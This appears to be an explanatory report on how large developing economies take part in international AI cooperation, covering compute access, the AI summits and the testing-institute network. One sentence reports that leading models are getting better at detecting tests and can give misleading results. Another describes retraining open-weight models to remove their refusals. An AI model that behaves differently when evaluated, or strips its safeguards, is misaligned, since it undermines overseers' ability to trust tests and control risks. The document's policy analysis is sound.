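# Access to AI and control of its risks in international cooperation: the position of large developing economies

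## The two purposes of AI cooperation and why they can conflict

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the meetings, institutions, agreements and trade rules through which governments try to shape a technology that very few of their countries build. It has two purposes. The first (the access agenda) is to spread the benefits of AI by getting computing power, models, data, skills and funding to countries that lack them. The second (the risk agenda) is to identify and limit the dangers of AI by studying and testing models, agreeing on standards, reporting incidents and sometimes holding a model back from release.

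Governments work on both access to AI and control of its risks at the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, in the United Nations, in the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), in a network of government testing institutes, and in a new organisation that China has founded. The United States also uses export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. Membership of these groups varies a great deal, so a country can help to plan the spread of AI and still have no seat where others decide which models are too dangerous to release. For the large developing economies, here India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China, the question is whether those that lead on one agenda are also excluded from the other.

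### The access agenda

Compute usually comes up first because it is expensive and scarce. It consists of specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centres that house them. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes how three of the five countries provide it. India's government subsidises access for startups, researchers and universities to about 18,000 GPUs that private companies own and run. The subsidy can cover the whole cost for a startup building a large general-purpose model, and firms that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2–4%. Brazil's government owns the country's main research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, and gives time on it mostly to academics. South Africa also runs a public centre and opens it to researchers from neighbouring countries.

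A country can get AI models in three ways. It can pay to use a model that runs on the developer's servers, download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run), or train its own. Paying is the quickest way but leaves the country most exposed, since the developer can withdraw the service. Most countries cannot train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The UN's scientific panel on AI has argued that this matters less than it seems. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised countries to consider narrower systems, or open-weight models adapted with rented compute and local data.

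But local data is a weak point. The same panel found that data receives the least investment, even though it has the highest reuse value. LatAm-GPT, a regional language model, is one attempt to fill the gap. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean institutions contribute text to it under licence. Sharma and Munga explain that the contributors generally keep control of their data and grant only limited rights to train on it.

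Skills and money are harder to transfer. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, usually for better pay and equipment. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly industrial policy. Capacity building refers to programmes of training, funding and technical help that let a country use, build or oversee AI for itself.

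*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) uses a trade model of 85 countries to test whether a poor country with cheap electricity could pay its way by selling computing to the rest of the world. Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute, and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Modest problems with financing, regulation or trust can wipe out an advantage of that size. Lokshin concludes that credibility with buyers, including political alignment with them, matters more than the price of electricity. If that is right, a country's diplomatic position affects its access to AI even where no law excludes it.

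Most of these governments are not trying to build the world's best model. Sharma and Munga find two common aims in strategies across the Global South, a loose political term for developing countries. One is economic development, mostly by using AI in farming, health, schools and public services. The other is economic security, which means depending less on foreign suppliers who might raise prices or cut off access.

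### The risk agenda

The mildest part of the risk agenda is a shared scientific account of what AI can do and what might go wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN released in July 2026, is the broadest attempt so far. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities.

Testing is more demanding. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (some under other names) to run evaluations, but the work is difficult even for these institutes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that leading systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and can produce misleading results.

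Standards specify what a test should measure and what a developer must do, so that one country can interpret test results from another. Other governments and companies learn from incident reports when a system has failed or someone has misused it. Both standards and incident reports depend on countries taking part, since a report about a faulty model does little good in a country that never receives it.

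Restrictions differ because they take access away. A developer can delay a model or offer it only to selected customers, and a government can forbid the export of chips or models. So far companies have made many of these decisions alone. The panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set for themselves. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) treats this as a central difficulty for international governance. States have power over markets, infrastructure and the firms, but a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

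### Who has the compute and the models

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The gap is growing, with the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taipei reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

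The UN panel still uses older figures, which give the United States 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. These match what Epoch AI found for May 2025. The data behind such counts is limited, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance. The customs figures are newer and probably a better guide, but both give the same ranking.

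India's public pool of 18,000 GPUs would be about 0.1% of world AI computing capacity if every chip in it were as good as an Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, puts world capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on that widely used chip.

National shares also don't show who owns the machines. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company based in Seattle may therefore control a data centre in São Paulo or Jakarta. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities on a country's territory from those linked to firms headquartered there. It records four supply-chain positions on Vietnam's territory and one linked to Vietnamese firms. Switzerland has one on its territory and nine linked to Swiss firms.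 Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves that the government is in control.

Model development is almost as lopsided. Of the notable models released in 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa do not appear in that count, but this does not prove they produced none, because the count shows only selected places and draws on a hand-picked list. Researchers are similarly concentrated. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) relays a finding that three-quarters of the researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 worked for American or Chinese employers.

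### Where the agendas conflict

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. An attacker can use it to break into a hospital's records, while the hospital's security staff can use it to find and repair the same flaws first. The developer often cannot tell from a single request which of the two is asking, so it limits the model to organisations it has vetted. Vetting is easiest for customers the developer already knows and its government already trusts, and most of those are likely to be at home or in allied countries. A hospital in Jakarta or a bank in Johannesburg then goes without the repair tool. The restriction protects them as long as attackers also lack the capability. Once attackers get it from a rival model or a stolen copy, institutions without access are worse off than those with it.

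The conflict depends partly on how long a restriction lasts. A short restriction that lets defenders everywhere prepare could serve both agendas, while a long one that exempts only a short list of countries serves those countries. This conflict is now a practical concern. Chesterman remarks that by mid-2026, cybersecurity worries after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of changing the political calculation about limits on AI.

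Open-weight release creates the opposite problem. A university in Brazil can download an open-weight model, adapt it to Portuguese medical notes and run it on its own machines without needing permission or risking that a foreign company will switch it off. But a criminal group can also download the model, retrain it to drop its refusals and run it unmonitored. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the copies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) calls for both open-weight models as a public good and safeguards to keep openness from spreading risk. These goals are compatible for models with modest abilities but become hard to reconcile near the frontier, because the lack of outside control that makes an open model valuable to a developing country also worries the people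 trying to contain its risks.

The same chips can train a crop-disease classifier or a system for planning cyberattacks, and a customs officer inspecting them cannot tell which they will be used for.

The conflict is limited, because most of the access agenda involves capabilities well below those that raise concerns about risk. A speech dataset in Yoruba or a course for hospital administrators doesn't help anyone build a weapon. This is why the UN panel could suggest that countries avoid many AI risks by choosing narrower systems. Followed for long enough, however, this advice leaves only a few countries with the strongest tools, so governments that list economic security among their aims have reason to be wary of it.

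### Where they need each other

A health ministry that wants to use a foreign chatbot in its clinics has to know whether the chatbot gives correct advice in the local language about local diseases and the medicines in stock. To find out, it needs test data, some computing power and people who can design a test. Without these, the ministry can only refuse the product or rely on the seller's claims, so it has no safe way to adopt it.

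The same ministry also cannot help police AI, because it cannot check a developer's claims, notice a new kind of failure or contribute a useful incident report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most countries, including many advanced economies, are in this position with the most capable models and depend on systems they can neither inspect nor audit. Secrecy limits what even skilled outside researchers can verify. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

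Testing capacity therefore belongs to both agendas, and it draws on the same scarce trained people, local data and computing time that the access agenda is meant to supply. A government that funds evaluators also builds the expertise it needs to use AI well. This is the strongest practical reason for treating the two agendas together, even for people who care about only one of them.

### Small groups or wide membership

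If a few countries build nearly all the leading models, it is natural to think that they should settle the rules. Small groups are faster, since each extra member can delay an agreement while the technology moves on. They can also keep secrets. A test report explaining exactly how a model can assist an attack is itself useful to attackers, and officials will share it only with governments they trust. Chesterman's review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses Maas's account of how informal, like-minded groups settled earlier arms-control norms, even where this split the wider system of rules. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a more competitive case for small groups, arguing that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

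However, these arguments support different small groups. If the group is meant to bring together the few countries that build frontier models, it has to include China, whose companies build many of them. A group of American allies chosen for trust and secrecy would exclude China, the second-largest developer. Like-minded democracies can move quickly and keep their test results private, but their group would not cover a major source of the risk.

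One argument for wide membership is that AI crosses borders easily. Companies can move to countries with permissive rules, and an attacker needs only one country with weak rules. States also have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. So far, membership has been narrow. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while at least a hundred were party to none.

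Outsiders also overlook some risks. The Oxford initiative lists disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work as harms that fall disproportionately on developing countries and that global discussions rarely put first. Okolo and Raji compare the African Union's 2024 AI strategy with the European Union's AI Act. The African strategy has separate categories for environmental risks, including electronic waste and data centres' strain on water supplies, and for risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. The European Act instead classifies systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A country that copies the European scheme because it is the best known may get rules that fit its problems badly and that it lacks the staff to enforce.

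Wide membership slows agreement, and funding even more. Chesterman recalls that when UN members discussed global AI governance in 2024, they did not want ambitious new institutions and were even less willing to fund them. The right size probably depends on the task. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities suit a small group with secure channels, but incident reports and safety standards lose much of their value when most of the world does not receive the reports or apply the standards. The Oxford initiative suggests a third option, in which countries from any bloc form coalitions around a shared need, such as compute or skills. That could work well for access, but it is less clear that it could restrain a frontier developer outside the coalition.

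### Kinds of absence

A country may be missing from a declaration or a membership list for three reasons, which look the same from outside. It may not have been invited or admitted, it may have been free to join and declined, or it may have lacked the staff, money or technical means to do what membership required. Each reason calls for a different remedy. An invitation solves the problem for a country that was excluded, but not for one that lacks the means to take part. Money and training help with a lack of means, but they will not win over a government that objects to the text.

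It can be hard to tell whether a government chose to stay out, was excluded, or lacked the capacity to take part. A government may decline an offer because other countries set the terms before it arrived, which is legally a choice but close to exclusion in practice. Another may say it stayed away on principle when it had no one to send. Stated reasons are therefore useful evidence, but it is usually more informative to look at who received an invitation, when they received it, and what members had to contribute.

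In a fourth situation, which membership lists don't show, a country can belong to a body but have no influence in it. Its diplomats attend, but other governments draft the text and their experts run the tests. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* summarises the UN panel as saying that the AI divide includes the capacity to regulate and to influence international governance, as well as access to the technology. The article adds that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Delegations from countries without one start at a disadvantage because they have no settled position to defend.

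### Why these five countries

India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China are home to about two-fifths of the world's people, and all belong to both the G20 and BRICS. A safety standard that they ignored would not be global in any useful sense, and a programme for spreading AI that excluded them would leave much of the need unmet. They also have more choice than smaller states. Okolo and Raji name Bangalore, São Paulo, Jakarta and Johannesburg among the cities emerging as AI hubs, and India, Brazil and South Africa already pay for public computing. When a very poor country is absent from a safety initiative, the reason is often simply that it lacks the means to take part. When one of these five is absent, it is worth asking whether it was kept out or chose not to join.

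China fits the group awkwardly because it presents itself as a developing country in its diplomacy but is a frontier AI developer. It ranks first in the world for AI publications, citations and patent grants, by Stanford HAI's count. It can offer other countries models and infrastructure, which the other four can do only on a small scale. But it also faces restrictions. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its computing performance, a gap that 何's article attributes to weaker chips and export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. In the same negotiation, China can therefore be a supplier of access, a country denied access and a source of the risks that others want to control. Excluding the other four from safety work mainly denies them a say over systems that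 foreigners build, while excluding China leaves out some of the developers.

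## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits bring together heads of government, ministers and company executives, usually with a new host. Britain began the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of frontier models. By the fourth summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subject was how to spread AI. All five large developing economies have signed at least one summit text, but they are mostly absent from the agreements on testing.

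### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI. The signatories included India, Brazil, Indonesia and China, but not South Africa. They affirmed that AI should be developed and used "in a manner that is safe" (AI Safety Summit, 2023). They also welcomed existing cooperation on inclusive growth and sustainable development, but set out no programme for widening access to AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, credits the summit with producing the first AI safety institutes and a system of scientific reporting on risk.

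The most practical agreement at Bletchley was that states would take part in testing new models before release, but far fewer governments joined it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, together with ten companies. None of the five large developing economies is on the list, although four of them had agreed that frontier AI was dangerous.

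The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They called for new or larger safety institutes and an international network to connect them. Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary commitments, including to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Research ICT Africa notes in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* that the hosts had by then added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. India and Indonesia did not sign the leaders' declaration, but they joined a broader ministers' statement the next day.

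The Paris summit, which France co-chaired with India in February 2025, widened the subject much further. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the signatories called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and warned against market concentration. On access, the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) describes a new platform to support public-interest projects with data, computing power, talent and financing. Research ICT Africa reports an investment of $400 million in a related initiative, Current AI. India and nine other countries separately adopted a charter on AI in the public interest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*, the charter favours open public goods and smaller, more local models.

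The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could stifle the industry. The British government thought the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. (This statement is separate from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026.)

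| Summit text | Endorsers | Which of the five signed | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | India, Brazil, Indonesia, China | 15 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | All five | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | India, Brazil, Indonesia, China | 0 |

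Singh and colleagues produced the counts in the right-hand column. The counts are a crude measure, but the drop is too large to be explained by drafting style.

### The New Delhi declaration

India opened its summit to the public. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put recorded attendance at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and about 100 at Bletchley. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

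Diplomats had settled the text before the summit opened, and the main thing left to negotiate there was who would sign. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for EU delegations dated 10 February, contains a draft that matches the final version almost word for word.

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras:

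- **Democratising AI resources:** affordable connectivity and access to the basic inputs for AI.
- **Economic growth and social good:** open-source applications "where appropriate", and the reuse of successful projects in other countries.
- **Secure and trusted AI:** security, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation.
- **Science:** fewer barriers to research infrastructure, and more collaboration across borders.
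- **Access for social empowerment:** an exchange of knowledge about using AI to widen participation in society.
- **Human capital:** AI literacy, retraining for workers and courses for public officials.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** systems that use less energy and cost less to run.

Only the third pillar mainly concerns risk, and its wording is mild. The signatories state that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of suitable policy frameworks. They do not name a dangerous capability or ask developers to test for one.

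The text uses weak verbs throughout. In most of the pillars the governments "take note of" an initiative, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that it exists without promising to support it. The text describes nearly every product it mentions as "voluntary" or "non-binding". Governments that wanted to do more had to endorse the products individually, and far fewer did.

### What the summit produced

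The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the product most central to the access agenda, is a framework for widening access to foundational resources such as computing power, datasets and open models, and supporting innovation suited to local needs. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations supporting it, while CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, gives 22 countries. The declaration gives the charter no budget, and no signatory has to provide anything under it.

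The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools for checking AI systems. According to CPPR, it includes benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Any country can take the tools it needs and adapt them to its own rules. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the tools, so India and the contributors bear most of the cost. By February 2026, UNICEF and twenty-two countries, including Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria, had endorsed the Commons, but the United States had not. Participants have no duty to use the tools and accept no liability if a system fails.

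This product of the New Delhi summit does more than any other to connect access to AI with control of its risks. It could give a health ministry a free test for a foreign chatbot, but not the staff or computing power to run it.

The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons collects examples of AI in use. Each entry uses a standard format to describe a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it required. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India. Singh and colleagues say that it needs modest resources and suits countries with a common-law tradition, and that African courts are now piloting it. They also warn that the collection will go out of date without a permanent institution and stable funding. They are close to the project, since Carnegie India contributed to it. They suggest adding failed projects too, which would probably be as useful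 to a ministry deciding what to buy.

Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of India's national AI mission, explained that "global AI commons" meant a repository of use cases for others to share, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*. The name had led some people to expect more.

The International Network of AI for Science Institutions is meant to connect research bodies and pool their capabilities across regions. The declaration describes it as voluntary and collaborative, and names no funder. Its value to a laboratory in Indonesia would depend on whether better-equipped members let outsiders use their machines, which they are not obliged to do.

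Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect. The companies pay for this work themselves and face no penalty if they fail to deliver. They are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary disclosure scheme that began in the G7. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, presents this reporting as the way to assess whether the companies keep their commitments.

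In Seoul, companies made promises about when a model would be too dangerous to release, while in New Delhi they promised usage data and better performance in languages such as Hindi or Swahili. Better language testing is also a safety measure, since a model that behaves well in English may not do so in other languages, but it doesn't constrain what a company builds.

Working groups also produced several smaller texts, including retraining principles that 24 countries endorsed and an alliance for inclusion that 20 countries and UNICEF backed.

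None of these products came with much public money. India had proposed a common funding facility before the summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, but the declaration does not include one. The UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion global fund while in New Delhi, but this was not a product of the summit.

The large sums announced were private investments in India. Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements at over $200 billion. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises committed $100 billion to data centres by 2035. India's government also set a target of 100,000 GPUs for its public pool by the end of 2026. CPPR puts the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs at the time of the summit, about twice the figure that Sharma and Munga give. If these plans are carried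 out, the summit's largest effect on access will be in India.

### Why the United States and China both signed

The American delegation signed the declaration within days of its head, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control" and singled out the UN's new dialogue on AI governance for its "atmosphere of fear". Signing was consistent with these objections because the declaration creates no regulator or rules, refers to respect for national sovereignty, and does not mention the UN. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal international structures.

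The United States also had a commercial reason to sign. Kratsios argued that developing countries lack finance and technical skill, and he offered American help with both. Several US agencies would finance purchases of American AI technology, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help governments use it. Partner countries could also include their own leading companies in the package. The declaration favoured wide adoption of AI, which suited a government that wanted to sell the chips, cloud services and models. Signing was also easier because the Trusted AI Commons was a separate product, so Washington could sign the main text without taking part in it.

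China's reasons for signing can only be inferred, but the text required very little of it. Chinese developers could continue to release models without outside inspection. The favourable language on open-source applications suited an industry that publishes many open-weight models, and the respect for national sovereignty matched Beijing's established position on internet governance. China had also signed at Bletchley and Paris. Refusing to sign a text about sharing benefits, at the first summit in the series hosted by a developing country, would have been hard to reconcile with its claim to speak for such countries.

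India had its own reasons for asking so little. In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Basu (2026) argues that India favours shared repositories because they raise its standing in the Global South without forcing it to take sides between the large powers. India has offered similar portals for digital public services and for cybersecurity. But it was not neutral on everything, and during the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain coalition.

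Brazil lost out from this approach. President Lula came to New Delhi to defend a central role for the UN but got little of what he wanted, according to *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026). The final text mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism, and instead supports "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies take part alongside states. *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Lula was reluctant to sign for this reason and that Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. The draft of 10 February had the same omissions, so Brazil's objections seem to have changed nothing in the last days of negotiation. A reference to the UN might have satisfied Brazil but led the United States not to sign.

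### How many governments signed

Published counts of signatories differ because the list kept growing and some writers count organisations as countries. On 20 February India's IT minister said that more than 70 had signed and that he was holding back the declaration to "maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The next day the total was 88, which TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

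The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Reports of "92 countries" are therefore slightly too high.

South Africa is not among the 90, although it signed in Paris. It could evidently have joined, since India worked hard to add names and accepted more after the summit. It is unclear whether South Africa decided against the text or never got round to signing it. Many other African countries are also missing. Nalwoga, writing for the African digital-policy group CIPESA, counted 11 African endorsers, and the ministry's list now has 12. She also counted only two African heads of state at the summit, from Mauritius and Seychelles. Nalwoga suspects either that India consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities, and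 also mentions the cost of regularly attending such meetings. Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons but is not listed on the declaration, which suggests that some governments were choosing between texts.

### Did the summit give up on safety?

In January 2026, before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues wrote in *Reframing Impact* that the original vision of a safety summit had been diluted over time. Alanoca and Okolo saw the same shift away from governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI champions. They also objected that civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions in New Delhi on the day the leading technology executives attended, which left few people able to challenge what the executives said.

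Supporters answer that the earlier summits focused too narrowly. The South Centre argues that recent high-level AI events had marginalised many developing countries' priorities, and that New Delhi put those priorities at the centre. Research ICT Africa, which also criticised the summit, adds that discussion of frontier risks tends to draw attention away from harms already present in its region, such as targeted hate and election interference. Singh and colleagues point to the Trusted AI Commons as evidence that India stayed committed to safety even though it did not press for the word "safety" in the declaration. Brookings notes that safety work continued around the summit, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented a new international report on the risks of advanced AI.

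The supporters are right that access is a proper subject for a summit and that shared testing tools contribute to safety, but this doesn't answer the main complaint. At Bletchley and Seoul, the companies that build the most capable models at least made promises about testing them and holding them back. The New Delhi summit added nothing to those promises and set up no way to check whether the companies had kept them. The tools in the Commons are useful, but they mostly help governments examine products already on sale, after the decisions that the first two summits were about.

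The large developing economies had no part in the testing agreement of 2023, and the summits' later change of subject did not bring them into that work. By 2026 the summits had largely stopped discussing that kind of agreement.

### Were the access promises empty?

The opposite criticism is that India dropped the hard questions on risk and also avoided those on access. Görgen notes that the declaration has no provision for technology transfer, no compulsory licensing of models, and no measure against the market power of the largest companies. He argues that a voluntary structure leaves the present distribution of power unchanged. Basu similarly argues that a repository's description of a successful project doesn't give another country the equipment or money to copy it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, fear that developing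 countries will end up renting models from large American companies.

CPPR gives the best defence of the voluntary approach. Because countries could choose which parts to join, nearly 100 could engage without first agreeing on a single binding text. A country like Nigeria or Tanzania gains from free benchmarks for checking a system before the government buys it. The South Centre regards the declaration as a statement of priorities that governments can develop further at the UN. Even Basu accepts that the repositories have some use and come without conditions.

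The United States, which has most of the technology to share, would almost certainly not have signed a declaration with binding duties to share it. In that sense, the declaration had to be voluntary to attract a long list of signatures. But this does not explain the charter's lack of funding. At the Paris summit a year earlier, a group of willing governments and funders had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to public-interest AI without universal agreement, and India could have sought something similar for the charter.

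### Delivery and the next summit

The New Delhi products are difficult to follow because nobody has the job of tracking them. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summit series has no secretariat and no system for checking one summit's promises at the next. In March 2026 they described many of the initiatives as still at an early stage.

The Trusted AI Commons has the clearest record of practical work. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI and others asked the public to submit, by 31 March 2026, open-source tools that measure safety and trustworthiness. The organisers said the submissions would help shape the Commons. The first contributions to India's repository were therefore to come through institutions based largely in Europe and North America. The Impact Commons had documented cases such as Adalat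 AI by April, but Singh and colleagues were still asking who would maintain it. On the company commitments, Brookings reports that a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework is in preparation.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-chair that meeting and hold its own in 2028, although Hickok and colleagues described this as unconfirmed in March. Singh and colleagues would like Switzerland to explore an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, that could independently audit AI models for countries unable to do so themselves. This would bring model testing back to the summits, this time in a form open to developing countries. The institution would need a large and reliable budget, which no summit has yet provided.

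A more immediate worry is attendance. The next summit will be in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to help participants who would otherwise struggle with visas and costs. Without that help, some people who could attend the New Delhi summit will be unable to go.

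## Who tests the models: the network of safety institutes and the Global Partnership on AI

While the summits turned to other subjects, a smaller group of ten members continued to test frontier models jointly, through their institutes, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the five large developing economies belongs to it. India and Brazil belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a larger body that governments now run with the OECD, but it focuses on policy research and company disclosure and does not test models itself.

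### How the network began and who belongs

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Its experts first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary from IAPS, another American think tank, notes that nearly the same governments signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Kenya did not sign it, and Germany and Italy, which did, take part in the network only through the European Union.

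In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, set itself four tasks: research on risks, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and "inclusion". Under inclusion, members planned to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, but did not offer those countries membership.

Members dropped "safety" from the network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name fits the work fairly well, because members mostly study how to measure models and leave each government to decide what to do about the results. The US standards agency NIST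 (2026) said its AI centre, the American member, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The mission statement gives no admission criteria or application procedure. It describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so a candidate presumably needs a public body that can do technical work and the agreement of existing members. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, the same ten were still the only members when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

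Members gain a say in what the network tests and how, practice in running tests alongside more experienced institutes, and some access to each other's results. Outsiders can still use much of what the network produces. Its first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, is public and explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities, keep usable logs and make results comparable with those of other testers. The network, now called NAAIMES for short, expects governments outside the group to need such methods too (NAAIMES, 2026). An Indonesian ministry, for example, can read the guide but had no part in deciding what went into it.

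### Why the five are outside

India was not a member of the network in July 2026, and UK AISI's account of that month's meeting mentions companies and civil society groups but no observer governments. UK AISI had announced that members would meet during the New Delhi summit in February, so India would have hosted a network it did not belong to. India's government announced a safety institute in 2025, but in October 2026 the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one, warning that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

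Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China also have no formal status in the network. It is not publicly clear whether any of them asked to join. They are most likely absent because the founders started from the Seoul leaders' declaration, which none of the five had signed.

Kenya had not signed that declaration either. In Seoul it joined only the broader ministers' statement, as India and Indonesia did, but six months later it became a founding member of the network and they did not. Kenya has a lower income per head than any of the five, and a much smaller technology industry than India. Its admission shows that the founders were willing to include countries outside the Seoul list and did not require members to be wealthy or have a frontier developer. A lack of resources is therefore a weak explanation for why the larger countries were absent, although a government without a suitable institute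 would have had nobody to send. China is a separate case, because several members treat it as a strategic rival and would hesitate to show it how they test for dangerous abilities.

### A joint test in ten languages

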